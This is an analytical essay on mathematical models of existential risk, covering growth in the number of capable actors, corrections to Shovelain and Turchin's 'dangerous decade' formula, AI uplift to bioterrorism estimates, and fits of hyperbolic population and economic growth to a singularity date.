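| Length of AI cyber tasks | Doubled every 4.7 months to February 2026, then faster | Up since measurement began | Longer tasks mean more harm, and real defences don't improve |
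| Capability of open-weight models | Same as closed models if the lag is constant | No series before open-weight models existed | Everyone who can run a model can also use it to cause harm |
| Unauthorised intrusions by laboratories' agents | None without a count of agent activity | No series | Small intrusions become more frequent in step with catastrophic ones |

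## Projecting risk from a growing number of capable actors

The simplest way to turn these indicators into a risk estimate is to assume that every capable actor, whether a state, a group or one person, is equally likely to cause a catastrophe. The hazard rate is then the number of actors multiplied by the yearly probability that a given actor causes one. To project the risk, an analyst only has to project the number of actors.

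### A fixed number of actors

Only a few people have so far had the power to end technical civilisation. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked out what would follow if biotechnology gave the same power to thousands or millions. He let *E* be the number of such people and *P* the probability that any one of them uses the power in a given year. One person refrains for a year with probability 1 − *P*. All *E* of them refrain for a year with probability (1 − *P*)^*E*, and for *y* years with probability

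*S*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

Setting this equal to one half gives a median lifetime of about ln 2/(*EP*), or 0.7/(*EP*). This is the constant-hazard model again, with *h* = *EP*.

The result depends heavily on *P*, the chance that a person with the power to end civilisation uses it in a given year, which nobody has measured. If a million people have that power and *P* is one in a billion, civilisation's median lifetime is about 700 years. If *P* is one in a million, the median falls to about eight months. Sotos estimated *E*, the number of people with the power, from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. He put the median lifetime of human civilisation at decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave.

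Sotos also proposed that biotechnology might destroy most civilisations before they spread, which could explain why astronomers have found no sign of others in a galaxy with billions of stars. If the hazard is constant, about one civilisation in 10²⁴ survives for 80 median lifetimes. For humanity, the end of technical civilisation would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never rebuilt it.

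Sotos then let the number of actors grow. Growth of 1% a year cuts a median lifetime of 600 years to about 190.

### From more actors to a "dangerous decade"

In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) consider much faster growth in the number of actors. They criticise Sotos for holding this number constant, overlooking his calculation with 1% growth, and build their own model in stages.

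One projection starts from Sotos's formula, which calculates the probability of catastrophe over time from the number of groups able to cause one and the chance per year that each group does. With 100 groups, each with a 0.00001 chance per year, the probability that a catastrophe has occurred reaches 10% after about 100 years and 95% after about 3,000.

In the next model, the number of actors grows exponentially, *n*(*t*) = *n*₀e^(*kt*), because equipment gets cheaper and more people can buy it. The doubling time is assumed to be about two years, by analogy with Moore's law. Accounting for the distribution of wealth makes the growth faster, though still exponential. In the United States, wealth roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.59, so halving a price multiplies the number of people who can afford the item by 2^1.59, or about three.

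In the third stage, each actor becomes more dangerous as technology improves, so someone who could once have caused only a small accident may later be able to cause a large one. Shovelain and Turchin model the probability per actor as *b*e^(*c*e^(*dt*)), an exponential inside an exponential. They reason that a growing number of researchers keeps bringing catastrophic technology closer.

Last, they add more kinds of hazard. They count about ten main known types of existential risk, and the list keeps growing. They also think the doubling time may be getting shorter, but they leave this out of the formulas they plot.

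In one paper's projection, growth in the number of capable actors alone raises the cumulative probability of catastrophe from 1.4% in 2020 to 98.7% in 2030, though the paper describes the years as illustrative. It concludes that the risk goes from negligible to nearly inevitable in a "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s. If each actor also becomes more dangerous, the change takes less than three years.

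### Correcting the sum

The 98.7% comes from the formula

1 − 0.99999^(*t*e^(0.5*t*))

which contains two mistakes. The exponent multiplies the elapsed time *t* by the number of actors at the end of that time, as if all of them had been there from the start. Also, e^(0.5*t*) doubles every ln 2/0.5 = 1.4 years, not every two years.

Shovelain and Turchin came close to finding the first mistake. Elsewhere in the draft, they correctly write the formula as a product of each year's chance of survival. But in a comment beside it, someone asks where the product sign comes from and why they can't simply put *n*(*t*) into the first formula. They can't because the number of actors changes from year to year, so the formula has to account for each year separately. Sotos does this correctly in an appendix.

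Let *p* be the probability per actor per year. The hazard at time *t* is *pn*₀e^(*kt*), and its integral from 0 to *T* is *pn*₀(e^(*kT*) − 1)/*k*. The chance of survival is therefore

*S*(*T*) = exp(−*pn*₀(e^(*kT*) − 1)/*k*)

In their example, *pn*₀ is 0.00001, which represents one initial actor with a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The number of actors doubles every two years, so *k* = ln 2/2 = 0.347. After 20 years there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 actors, and the total exposure is 1,023/0.347, or about 2,950 actor-years. Multiplying this by 0.00001 gives a cumulative risk of about 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 3%.

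Correcting only the sum reduces the 98.7% figure to 36%, and correcting only the doubling time reduces it to 19%. Counting in whole years instead of continuously gives between 2.4% and 3.4%, depending on whether actors are counted at the start or end of each year.

Their clock starts ten years before 2020, so on the same illustrative calendar the two versions compare as follows.

| Year | Time since start | Shovelain and Turchin's table | Corrected |
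|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 years | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 2026 | 16 years | 37% | 0.7% |
| 2028 | 18 years | 76% | 1.5% |
| 2030 | 20 years | 98.7% | 3% |
| 2040 | 30 years | – | 61% |
| 2044 | 34 years | – | 98% |

The same table also overstates the risk when the number of actors stays constant. It gives a 95% chance of catastrophe after 200 years, but the formula gives 18%. The risk reaches 95% after 3,000 years, as the paper's text correctly states.

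The third stage has a more serious problem. Nearly all of the sudden jump comes from an assumed curve for the yearly probability per actor, and the draft includes no data to support it. In the plotted example, this probability rises from 0.016% to 37% in 2.8 years and soon passes 100%, which is impossible. Another comment in the draft is about whether to cap it. If each actor's danger instead doubled every two years, like the number of actors, the hazard would double every year. This is still ordinary exponential growth, and the probability of catastrophe would take about four and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%.

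Shovelain and Turchin also left open how to combine several kinds of hazard, and one equation consists only of question marks. If the hazards are independent, the analyst adds the hazard rates and multiplies the survival chances. Adding the probabilities themselves fails once they are large, since two hazards with a 60% probability each would give 120% instead of the correct 84%. Ten equal hazards have the same effect as multiplying *p* by ten. (Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn treats new kinds of hazard differently, as a separate chance of disaster with each draw.)

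### Why the rise is steep but the date is uncertain

The corrected probability still rises steeply, taking about 9 years to go from 10% to 90% and about 18 to go from 1% to 99%. A 10% probability corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.105 and a 90% probability to 2.30, which is 22 times as much. A quantity growing exponentially takes about four and a half doublings to increase 22-fold, whatever its starting level. Once the number of actors is well above its starting value, the length of the dangerous period therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

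The formula also implies that a median lifetime of *M* years with a constant number of actors falls to ln(1 + *kM*)/*k* years if that number grows at rate *k* per year. With Sotos's 600 years and 1% annual growth, this gives 195 years, close to his figure.

| Growth in the number of actors | Years to a 10% chance of catastrophe | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 600 | 1,993 |
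| 1% a year | 65 | 195 | 304 |
| Doubling every 20 years | 41 | 89 | 123 |
| Doubling every 3 years | 13 | 21 | 27 |
| Doubling every 2 years | 10 | 15 | 19 |

The "dangerous decade" depends on Shovelain and Turchin's assumption of a two-year doubling time, but few of the indicators of access have kept doubling that fast. The number of people able to build a virus from synthetic DNA has doubled about every three years. At that rate, the rise from 10% to 90% would take 13 years instead of 9. The price of writing DNA has halved only every 11 years since 2011. Under Shovelain and Turchin's own rule for wealth, the number of people who can afford it would double about every seven years, and the same rise would take about three decades.

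The starting level determines the date. A tenfold change in *p* moves the whole curve by ln 10/*k*, or 6.6 years. Shovelain and Turchin, who assumed faster growth, found a shift of about 5 years and counted it as a strength that even a large error in *p* moves the date so little. But nobody knows *p* to within a factor of ten. If the plausible values span a factor of a million, the date could fall anywhere in a 40-year range.

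The initial number of actors is just as uncertain. Shovelain and Turchin used 100 groups in their example without growth and a single actor in their example with growth. With the corrected curve and their calendar, the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% by 2039 if there is one actor at the start, and by 2026 if there are 100.

The curve is steep for a forecaster who knows *p*. But a forecaster who thinks *p* could lie anywhere in a millionfold range, with every order of magnitude equally likely, has to average many steep curves that start at different dates. That average takes more than thirty years to rise from 10% to 90%, so the forecaster's own estimate should not jump within a decade.

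The corrected formula is identical to the Gompertz law of human ageing, in which the yearly risk of death rises exponentially with age, doubling roughly every eight years. Shovelain and Turchin noticed the resemblance and compared the growing list of hazards to the diseases that accumulate in an ageing body. But any exponentially rising hazard produces the same survival curve, so the resemblance is not evidence that civilisations age. There are also no deaths of civilisation to fit the law to, whereas actuaries can use millions of human deaths.

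Shovelain and Turchin say the probability of catastrophe grows at least "double exponentially". In their basic case, the chance of survival falls as an exponential of an exponential, but the hazard rate grows only exponentially, so the formula has no singularity.

### Not all actors are equally dangerous

*Facing disaster* (Torres, 2018) lists the spread of destructive capability across society as one of humanity's three greatest challenges, alongside environmental degradation and misaligned AI. But Torres also thinks that the number of capable actors matters less than who they are. A thought experiment in *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares two worlds. In the first, nearly everyone has access to many weapons that could destroy the world. In the second, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can use it. The second world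 is more dangerous if everyone in the first is peaceful and some people in the second are not, even though a smaller share of its population could destroy it.

Many violent people have no reason to want a global catastrophe. *Who shapes global risk*, a post summarising Torres's work, notes that one can leave out most conventional terrorists, such as rebels fighting a government in a country where they hope to live. Others may want a catastrophe but not extinction. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres distinguishes between aiming to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, set off a global war, and cause human extinction. Each aim would need its own *p*, because a single value for all of them overstates the risk of extinction.

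*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* is less reassuring about motive. In its view, bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it is technically difficult, and many people and groups would attempt a catastrophe if the means were widely available. The rarity of past attacks cannot settle this because it limits only the product *EP*, so it is consistent with either a few capable people who are likely to act or many who rarely would. The risks in the two cases diverge as technology gets easier to use, because the second has a large pool of people whose chance of success can rise.

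States have different reasons to build such weapons, and those reasons change with politics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, found no evidence that any state programme had tried to develop biological weapons that threaten humanity's existence. They warned that deterrence could give states an incentive to develop them if relations became unstable or the treaty banning biological weapons broke down. A constant-*p* model doesn't capture such changes, because it keeps *p* the same even during a war between great powers.

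Actors also differ in ability. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. In their model, a few actors have great resources and very many have few, and more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step. They found that the perpetrator is most likely to be a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. If the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators.

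For example, suppose a state succeeds at each step 90% of the time and a lone amateur 30% of the time, and 1,000 amateurs try for every state that does. If the task takes ten steps, the state is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely to succeed as one amateur, so a success is 59 times as likely to come from the state as from all the amateurs together. If it takes three steps, the state is only 27 times as likely to succeed as one amateur, and a success is 37 times as likely to come from the amateurs as from the state. Doubling the number of amateurs therefore adds almost nothing to the risk of a ten-step task but almost doubles the risk of a three-step one.

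The count of actors in Sotos's formula therefore leaves out what may be the most important change, the removal of steps. It can also mislead people about which actors to watch. almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who think AI companies focus too much on lone attackers and too little on states and terrorist groups.

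In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the chance that one person or a group of up to five starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He considered AI systems that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and assumed that nobody took further precautions.

| | Without such AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
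| Chance per year of an epidemic from a lone attack | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02–1.4% | 0.15–13% |
| Median estimate of the report's reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises about sevenfold, so the average risk per capable person falls by about 40%, from 1.7 to 1.0 in 100 million per year. If Righetti is right, a model that keeps *p* constant while the number of actors grows would overestimate the increase in risk. The ranges are wide enough that the fall could easily be larger, smaller or absent.

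An epidemic of this kind is also far less severe than the end of civilisation. At an annual risk of 1.0%, Sotos's formula gives an even chance of such an epidemic within 69 years. If, purely for illustration, one in a thousand of these epidemics ended civilisation, the median time to that outcome would be 69,000 years.

### Actors who are not independent

Multiplying the survival chances assumes that actors decide independently. In practice, people work in groups and copy each other. If every attack needs ten people working together, 1,000 actors amount to 100 separate chances of an attack, which delays the curve by 6.6 years. Imitation raises the risk, because a successful attack may lead others to try.

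A million copies of one AI model have the same weights and probably the same dispositions, so they are closer to a single actor than to a million independent ones. Most of the uncertainty is about whether the model is dangerous at all. If there is a 10% chance that it is, the probability of catastrophe from the model cannot exceed 10%, however many copies people run. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* describes a history in which capable actors go from none to a few superpowers, then to millions of people with home laboratories, and finally to one superintelligent AI. Once there is only one actor, almost all the risk depends on its *p*.

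### Defence and the limits to growth

If defences reduce the probability per actor at a rate *g*, the hazard grows at *k* − *g* instead of *k*. It stays constant if *g* equals *k*. If *g* is larger, the hazard falls exponentially and the cumulative risk has a finite total, *pn*₀/(*g* − *k*). In the example with *pn*₀ equal to 0.00001, the risk over all future time would be about 0.1% if defences improved one percentage point a year faster than access grew. The same model can therefore predict near-certain catastrophe or near-certain survival, depending on the sign of *k* − *g*. Economic models of safety spending are attempts to explain what determines *g*.

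Shovelain and Turchin's own example of rapid growth, computer viruses, shows how much defence can matter. They note that the number of viruses grew about a thousandfold in the 1980s, and that roughly a million new pieces of malware appeared each day in the 2010s. People still use computers because most malware does limited damage and defenders have kept up well enough. A biological attack might be harder to contain, since nobody can patch a human body or restore it from a backup.

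As a defence, they propose a global control system that licenses a limited number of actors and watches for dangerous activity. They suggest that an AI, a stronger United Nations or one dominant country might run it, and warn that setting it up could itself be dangerous. In their model, a one-time 90% cut in the number of actors gains only 6.6 years if growth then continues at the same rate, whereas stopping the growth changes the shape of the curve.

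Growth also has to stop by itself at some point. Shovelain and Turchin say enrolment in machine-learning courses had been growing about tenfold a year since 2015. At that rate, 100,000 students in 2018 would have become 10 billion by 2023, more than the world's population.

Suppose that only 1,000 actors ever gain the capability, with *p* still at 0.00001. The number of actors reaches this ceiling after 20 years, when the probability of catastrophe is about 3%. The hazard then stays at 1% a year, as in Sotos's model, and the probability takes 220 years to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of 9. With a ceiling of a million actors, the probability would reach 90% long before growth stopped. The curve therefore rises steeply only if *p* is high enough that catastrophe is likely before the number of actors stops growing. If that number doubles every two years, it is about 0.24/*p* at the median date,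 which exceeds the world's current population if *p* is below 3 in 100 billion.

### Smaller catastrophes that stop the growth

Shovelain and Turchin raise another objection to their own conclusion. A smaller catastrophe might stop technological progress before anyone can cause a larger one, which would make global risk self-limiting. They cite an estimate by W. Wells that smaller catastrophes are two to three times as likely as larger ones.

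They do not give an equation for this, but one is easy to derive. Suppose a catastrophe that ends all progress and all further danger stays *r* times as likely as an existential one as both become more likely. Whichever comes first decides the outcome, and the existential catastrophe comes first with probability 1/(1 + *r*). For *r* between 2 and 3, the long-run probability of existential catastrophe is then 25–33% instead of 100%. If both risks grow faster, the first catastrophe comes sooner, but these odds don't change.

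This probably makes the limit look stronger than it is. A disaster that stops progress doesn't remove the abilities people already have. If growth stopped after 10 years in the corrected example, 32 actors would remain, and the median time to catastrophe would be over 2,000 years. If it stopped after 26 years, there would be about 8,200 actors, and the median would be less than nine years. An early halt therefore reduces the risk far more than a late one, which helps very little unless the disaster also destroys the laboratories or the knowledge.

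Shovelain and Turchin think it doesn't matter whether civilisation recovers from the smaller catastrophe, but a collapse without recovery would count as existential. They also think that if the number of actors grew fast enough, many smaller disasters could happen at once and add up to a global one. For example, several simultaneous engineered pandemics could overwhelm hospitals and vaccine makers that might have coped with one.

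### The 2020s so far

On Shovelain and Turchin's illustrative calendar, the version with increasingly dangerous actors made catastrophe nearly certain before the end of 2022. That did not happen, so at least its dates were wrong. The version in which only the number of actors grows is harder to reject. Humanity had a 63% chance of reaching 2026 under the faulty formula and more than 99% under the corrected one, so reaching 2026 favours the corrected curve by a factor of only 1.6. The chances of reaching 2030 are 1.3% and 97%, so survival until then would be strong evidence against the faulty formula's figures. It would still be a very weak test of the corrected curve, on which most of the danger comes after 2034.

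Evidence about the inputs has come in faster, and neither the price of DNA synthesis nor the 2025 laboratory trial suggests growth as fast as Shovelain and Turchin assumed. AI capabilities have doubled faster than every two years, but the number of capable actors does not necessarily grow as fast. Transformer points out that it is hard to identify what has prevented biological attacks, and harder to know whether AI is removing that obstacle.

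Shovelain and Turchin last worked on their draft in 2018 and later released it on the Effective Altruism Forum. By then, the author who posted it thought that AI and warfare with billions of drones outweighed the other risks, but still believed that the accumulated probability would grow faster than exponentially. In an older survey by the Millennium Project, *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects and Potential Strategies*, the average predicted date for a lone attacker's first use of a weapon of mass destruction was 2033. About half the participants chose a date between 2020 and 2040. Most of that period is still ahead, so their forecasts also remain largely untested.

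## Testing whether growth is accelerating towards a singularity

In the models of capable actors, the hazard can rise very steeply but stays finite at every date. Torres, who later wrote about which actors would destroy the world, went further in a 2009 blog post. *An Existential Risk Singularity?* suggests that humanity is approaching a point at which people create new existential risks faster than anyone can understand or control them.

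The post offers two kinds of evidence. The first is a count of existential risks. Humanity faced only a few before 1945, all very unlikely, while Bostrom's 2002 paper listed about 23. Torres expected many of the new risks to arise within three decades and concluded that the number would rise about twelvefold between 1945 and 2045. The second is a set of probabilities: a very low one for an asteroid impact, Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war in 1962, and Bostrom's and Rees's estimates of 25% and 50%.

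### A twelvefold rise in a century

A twelvefold rise over 100 years is growth of 2.5% a year (ln 12/100), or a doubling every 28 years. The world economy grew faster than that between 2000 and 2019. The 2.5% figure depends on when the new risks count as having arrived. All 23 were on Bostrom's list by 2002, and a twelvefold rise between 1945 and 2002 would be growth of 4.4% a year.

The start and end points of a curve don't determine its shape. Suppose there were two risks in 1945 and there will be 24 in 2045. A straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola can all be drawn through both points.

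| Curve | Risks in 1995 | 2045 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 13 | 24 | 25 | 36 |
| Exponential | 7 | 24 | 27 | 94 |
| Hyperbola | 4 | 24 | 53 | None: infinite in 2054 |

Before 2045, the curves differ most in the 1990s, so a count of risks from that decade would help to choose between them. But the count depends on what is treated as a single risk. Bostrom could have listed nanotechnology once or split it into accidents, weapons and runaway machines, and his list also includes catch-all entries for unforeseen consequences. A longer list may only mean that more people have started to think about the subject. A count also gives every risk the same weight, whereas Ord considers AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war.

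The probabilities are even harder to use because they cover different events and periods, and *An Existential Risk Singularity?* concedes that they are not fully comparable. The estimate for 1962 is 33% to 50% and the later one is 25% to 50%, so taken at face value, the figures don't rise after 1962. Torres also acknowledged that the Cold War might be an exception to the curve, and that the curve might not be exponential.

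If the growth is exponential, it has no singularity in the sense used here. The word causes confusion beyond this post too. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature, including accelerating change, the arrival of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Only one of the nine involves something becoming infinite in finite time, and he thought that few people, if any, considered it plausible. Torres's meaning is closest to the prediction horizon. It is reasonable to worry that people may not keep up with new dangers, but a growth curve cannot show when that would happen.

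### When growth becomes infinite at a finite date

Let *y* be the size of something that feeds its own growth, such as a population, an economy or a stock of technology. A simple equation covers all the relevant cases:

d*y*/d*t* = *a y*^(1+*b*)

Dividing by *y* gives the growth rate, *a y*^*b*. If *b* is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. A negative *b* means that growth slows as *y* gets larger, and a positive *b* means that it speeds up. Collecting the *y* terms on one side and integrating from a starting value *y*₀ gives

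*y*(*t*) = (*y*₀^(−*b*) − *abt*)^(−1/*b*)

For positive *b*, the bracket shrinks at a steady pace and reaches zero at

*t*\* = 1/(*b g*₀)

where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start. At that date *y* is infinite. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the same date in different notation.

For example, if *b* is 1, something that initially grows by 2% a year becomes infinite in 50 years. It doubles in 25 years, doubles again in another 12.5, then in 6.25, and the endless series of doubling times adds up to 50 years.

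Any positive *b*, however small, produces a singularity. With *b* equal to 0.1, the same 2% leads to infinity in 500 years. But a tenfold increase in size would raise the growth rate only from 2% to 2.5%, which would be easy to miss in historical data. Testing for a singularity therefore means testing whether *b* is above zero, and data that look almost exponential can't rule a singularity out.

Bellina and colleagues point out that the infinity depends on treating time as continuous. If growth happens in steps, such as once a year, the total is finite after every step, and one can calculate it for years beyond *t*\*. This offers little reassurance, because in the 2% example the yearly total is still finite at year 50 but grows to more than a hundred digits within another 15 years. No real population or economy could follow either version for long.

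### The population formula of 1960

The best-known singularity in this literature, predicted for autumn 2026, comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). Biologists had usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. *Doomsday* argued that people are different because they communicate, which lets them cooperate as if they were a single player in a game against nature. On this view, a larger population may improve its own living conditions and grow faster.

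Von Foerster and colleagues tested this on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit, with *t* as the year, was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

In the notation above, *b* is 1/0.99, or almost exactly 1. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve, and the fitted date, 2026.87, had a margin of 5.5 years either way. That date falls in mid-November, and the paper's title names Friday 13 November 2026. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, notes that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday.

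For the start of 2025, the formula divides 179 billion by (2026.87 − 2025)^0.99, or 1.86, which gives 96 billion people. The actual population was about 8.2 billion.

| Start of year | Population by the formula | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 2.1% | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 3.7% | 6.1 billion |
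| 2025 | 96 billion | 53% | 8.2 billion |

Population growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Yet the doomsday formula seemed to hold for three more decades, because growth in the 1960s was faster than it required and put the actual population ahead of its predictions. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) found that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. An analyst who compared only population totals would have missed the slowdown for about thirty years, though growth rates could have revealed it by 1980.

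The curve would have failed soon afterwards anyway. It required the world's population to be growing by 4% a year by 2002, and hardly any country has sustained that rate from births alone.

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his own time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But Yakovenko, using newer data, finds that population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then slightly faster, and switched to a much steeper curve around 1693. The curve that fits the earlier years has its singularity in 3130, and the one that fits 1700 to 2000 has it in 2030. He attributes the switch to coal-powered growth, which Elizabeth I could not have foreseen. If he is right, her prediction would have been wrong by about 1,100 years.

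Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola, which would make the population infinite in 2030, with a formula that predicts a peak of 8.23 billion that year. The data support the slowdown since 2000, but the date of the peak is an assumption, because the formula is symmetrical around the singularity date and would put a peak there whatever the recent data looked like.

### Why more people once meant faster growth

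The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the hyperbola in 1993, and Sandberg sets out Kremer's equations. Output depends on technology *A* and population *L* through *Y* = *Y*₀(*AL*)^*m*, where *m* is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed. Better technology produces more food, and people have more children until output per person falls back to subsistence level. Each person has some chance of a useful idea, and new ideas build on old ones, so technology's growth rate, *BL*, is proportional to population.

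The hyperbola follows in two steps. Holding *Y*/*L* constant makes *L*^(1−*m*) proportional to *A*^*m*, so population grows *m*/(1 − *m*) times as fast as technology. Substituting the growth rate of technology gives

d*L*/d*t* = *B* × *m*/(1 − *m*) × *L*²

This is the general equation with *b* equal to 1. Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on fitting one long curve. When the end of the last ice age cut regions off from each other, those that started with more people developed technology and grew faster.

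The explanation requires both that more people produce more ideas and that better technology leads to more people. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that technology grows at a rate *BLA*^(−*d*), where a larger *d* means they get harder faster. Population still rises as *A*^(*m*/(1−*m*)), so there is a singularity if *m*/(1 − *m*) is greater than *d*. If *m* is one half, growth keeps accelerating for any *d* below 1. But if better technology no longer leads to more people, the population term drops out, and growth slows for any *d* above zero.

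That second case resembles what happened in the twentieth century. As people became richer they had fewer children, a change called the demographic transition, and better technology raised living standards instead of population. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to explain why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150 years, even though world output has accelerated over 10,000 years.

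Feedback loops other than Kremer's could also produce a singularity. In models that Sandberg reviews, an economy that reinvests in research and machinery can reach one even with a fixed population, if past ideas and capital together give increasing returns to research. In such a model, the demographic transition would delay the singularity but not prevent it.

### Fitting output instead of population

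Roodman fitted his model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he considered it a better measure of the capacity to innovate than population. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He also added randomness to the growth equation, so that plagues, wars and lucky inventions could make growth deviate from a smooth path. He had hoped this would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable.

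In the fitted model, starting from 2019, the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹. The median date for output to become infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026), a technical version of the work, has the same median.

The figure of 1 in 10⁶⁹ is not a realistic probability, because it assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct, and Roodman's own test gives reasons to doubt that. For each date in the series, he refitted the model to the earlier data only, simulated many possible futures and checked where the real figure fell among them. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, so the model underestimated the speed of the industrial revolution. If the model were right, the chance of results that high for any three given dates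 would be 1 in 1,000. All four figures since 1990 fell low in the simulated range, so the model overestimated recent growth.

From 2000 to 2019 the world economy only doubled, growing 3.7% a year, while the smooth curve behind the 2047 date rises 2.5-fold. Roodman projects that the curve will reach $500 trillion ten years before the singularity and $30.7 quadrillion one year before, a 61-fold rise. Output on the curve is therefore proportional to 1/(2047 − *t*)^1.79, which makes *b* about 0.56. Its growth rate is 1.79/(2047 − *t*), or 6.4% in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026.

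Roodman's fit points to an economic explosion in 2047, but he does not conclude that one will happen then. He calls the fit an "outside view", drawn only from the historical record, and contrasts it with the "inside view" that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as populations stop growing and poorer countries catch up. Some earlier slowdowns ended in a burst of innovation, so he does not treat the present one as proof that acceleration is over. He also argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, because a constant rate requires *b* to be exactly zero and nothing obvious would hold it there.

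Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made the more basic objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that figures for the distant past are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. The historians McEvedy and Jones, whose population estimates Roodman calls widely used, admitted that their early figures were hypothetical. The economic series adds little independent information for those years, because its first value is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

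Without trustworthy ancient data, the main evidence for acceleration is that growth was slow before the industrial revolution and fast after it. A hyperbola fits that pattern, but so does a long period of slow exponential growth followed by a jump to a faster exponential rate. Hyperbolic growth should speed up by itself as the economy gets larger, whereas growth after a jump should stay at the new rate until something else changes, and the curve doesn't indicate when that will be. Yakovenko's switch around 1693 and Roodman's three high percentiles both fit a jump better than a single smooth curve.

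### How far the dates disagree

If history were following one hyperbola, different researchers should find roughly the same singularity. They don't.

| Work | Data | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, years 0–1958 | 2026.9 ± 5.5 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700–2000 | 2030 |
| Bellina and colleagues | Population, 1000–2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| Bellina and colleagues | World output, 700–2018 | 2048 ± 0.4 |
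| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | 2047 ± 16 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 27 milestones from the Milky Way to the internet | 2058 ± 18 |
| Bellina and colleagues | 20 turning points from the origin of life to 1990 | 2016 ± 3 |

The three singularity dates estimated from world population span 57 years, although the narrowest margin of error is seven months. The margins measure only how closely the data follow the chosen curve, so they don't account for a wrong choice of curve, end date or weighting. Bellina and colleagues required their population curve to pass through the true figure for 2020, after growth had slowed for half a century, which delayed the projected singularity to 2084. They conclude that a reliable date is almost impossible to estimate.

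A larger exponent can also offset a later singularity date, so different dates can fit the data reasonably well. Yakovenko recounts that Johansen and Sornette tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the population data up to 2000 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all close to the simple hyperbola's exponent of 1. According to the physics page *End of the world in 2026?*, a singularity around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also gives a reasonable fit.

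Some researchers defend the dates as signs of a coming change, not of a literal infinity. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* puts the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and interprets it as a transition to some new kind of behaviour. Bellina and colleagues reply that equations with no limits in them cannot be used to predict when real limits will start to matter. The population formula's record supports them, because the change came in the late 1960s, nearly sixty years before that formula's fitted date.

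### Milestones that did not arrive

Lists of milestones allow a direct test, because a curve fitted to past milestones also predicts when the next ones should occur. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) returned to a list of 28 milestones that he had compiled twenty years earlier from thirteen sources. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had used this list to argue that a technological singularity was near. Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so that shorter gaps between them mean faster change, and fitted two curves.

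| Next milestones | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Logistic (S-shaped) fit | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 | 2270 | 2515 |

Modis calls the first fit exponential because the pace of change multiplies by about 2.1 with each milestone, but in calendar time it is hyperbolic. Each gap between milestones is a little under half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total, and the fit predicts infinitely many milestones by about 2022. Modis reports that none of the five milestones arrived, and concludes that change is now at its fastest and will slow down.

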